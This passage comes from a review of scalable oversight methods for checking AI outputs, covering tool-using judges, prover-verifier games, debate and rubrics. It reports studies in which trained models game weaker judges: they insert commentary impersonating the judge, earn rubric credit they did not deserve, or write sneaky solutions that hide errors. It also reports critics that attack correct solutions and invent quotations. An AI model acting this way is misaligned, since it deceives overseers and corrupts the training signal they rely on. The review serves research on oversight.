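The researchers then sent the least certain 15% of sentences to people with this evidence and let the AI judge the rest. When several people's ratings were pooled by majority, this combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. Showing practiced raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

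Other studies find less harm from bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also used items on which an AI had low confidence. Its more successful form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most. Their gains from good advice outweighed their losses from bad advice.

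### Judges that search the web and run code

AI judges can use tools themselves. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that first selects tools that suit a pair of responses. One tool splits a text into claims and searches the web for each, and others run code or check calculations. The judge then reads the results and chooses a response. The table shows how often judges chose the response known to be better.

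| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual texts, the detailed prompt achieved most of the gain without search. Among other instructions, it told the judge to write its own answer first. On hard school mathematics, the judge with this prompt beat every version with tools, which reached only about 56%. On simple programming tasks, where good judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered agreement by up to 9%.

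The programming result is the most relevant to the hypothesis. Without tools, judges did worse than chance. The correct programs came from an existing collection and the wrong ones from GPT-4. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges preferred the style of model-written code. Running the programs largely overcame this preference, even though nothing penalised the style.

But the search tool checks only what a response says. The earlier answer, which consists of three true statements about ibuprofen, would pass because none of them prompts a search for interactions with lisinopril. The tool also treats every fact as relevant and leaves the final judge to decide which ones matter. It lets raters check for false padding, but not for true padding or misleading emphasis.

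The researchers examined 30 pairs that the judge with tools got wrong. In nine, it chose an unsuitable tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was a refusal. In 18, it made the same mistake with and without tools.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also change the policy so that its answers are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this for school mathematics with a game between a large model and a small one.

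The small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model, the prover, earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores as likely to be correct. These solutions must actually be correct when the prover is in its helpful role, and wrong when it is in its sneaky role. Each round retrains the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it learns to detect misleading solutions. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one, however plausible it looks.

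The researchers tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge, giving contractors 45 seconds for each one. When training rewarded only correct answers, solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The solutions grew longer even though a program checked every answer and no rater expressed a preference.

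Over successive rounds of the game, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they were about as accurate as they were on solutions from before training, while the model solved substantially more problems. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws. Training for checkable answers can therefore also produce a model that is good at hiding errors.

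The game also reduces performance. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training a solver only to be correct and using a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. In their experiment, the solver reached 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained much as in the original game 22.3%.

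The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which suggests that this approach can reduce unnecessary length. But Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also measured faithfulness only by the final answer, so the rewritten argument may not match the solver's reasoning.

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers. Both also use a task where the user needs only a clear argument for the right answer, so the results don't show whether such training would help with omissions or emphasis.

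### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, another model can argue against an answer before the judge decides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit of debate therefore comes from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacks.

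In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed.

Elasky and colleagues found that, with their main prompts, debate raised the judge's average F1 score for right and wrong answers by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and lowered its false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The other two pairings had no significant gain. They conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so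 the effect of each can't be separated. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single critique.

The results for human judges are encouraging but uncertain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single advocate produced no gain. But the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If there were 92 of them, which would fit the percentages, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing either. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

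Google DeepMind has gone further and trained a policy this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge accepted the solution less often.

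With ordinary training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Within the first third of training, the policy learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge in about 90% of its answers. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. This closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training's peak and the 77.3% reached by training on the true answers. Debate's stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop ordinary training.

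The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Directly restricting a cue made the checking work, so the two remedies were not really alternatives. The critic also learned to criticize correct solutions, even though its prompt told it to confirm them. When the judge was weakened further, the critic routinely invented quotations.

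Debate could in principle expose omissions and misleading emphasis, because a critic can describe what an answer leaves out. These training results do not show whether it does, because each problem had a single correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments on subjective questions.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria, each worth points. A pharmacist could include "warns about the kidneys" in a rubric for the ibuprofen question, and a layperson could then check for the warning. Rubrics are therefore the most promising of these methods for catching omissions, provided that whoever writes them knows what a good answer needs.

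Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. An AI judge marked each rubric criterion as met or not, and a panel of three stronger models later checked its marks. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the trained model increasingly gained points it had not earned. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

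Better marking didn't improve the answers overall. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table shows the average change in the panel's ratings without rubrics, which run from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
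| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

These rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. The share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about truth or things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern when one part of a job is easier to measure than the rest.

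The panel's judgements without rubrics are not ground truth. But AI judges usually favour long answers, so that known bias does not easily explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones here. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubrics and retrain, so they can't say how much of the decline that balance caused.

How developers add up the points also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose the kidney warning is worth three points and six easier items are worth one each. An answer with the warning and two easy items scores 5 out of 9, while one with all six easy items but no warning scores 6. Developers can avoid this by grouping criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

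*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to fit its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. But dropping criteria can't add one that nobody thought of. Emphasis also remains difficult, because someone would have to decide for each question which points should come first.

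### Cost and shared blind spots

A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a rater and a critic each miss 40% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 16% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% still get past both, and training can exploit those errors as before.

Stronger AI judges may share many of the weaker ones' blind spots. In the rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit for criteria that a response only partly met, or for content that it never stated. People and AI models seem to differ more, since Jain and colleagues got better results by combining them than from either alone. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over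 the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself.

All these methods take extra time or computation, which limits their use. A 50-minute review is impractical for every pair in a large preference dataset, and debate training needed more steps than ordinary training to reach its best accuracy. It makes sense to concentrate time-consuming checks where they are most likely to change the verdict, as Jain and colleagues did by sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. But this relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because people would not see the errors it accepted with high confidence.

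The helper's training can also pass on the raters' ignorance. CriticGPT learned from contractors in the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. If none of them knows that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, their ratings do little to train a critic to mention it, even if the critic's pretraining data included the fact. Inserting errors for the critic to find solves this only for errors that someone already knows how to insert.
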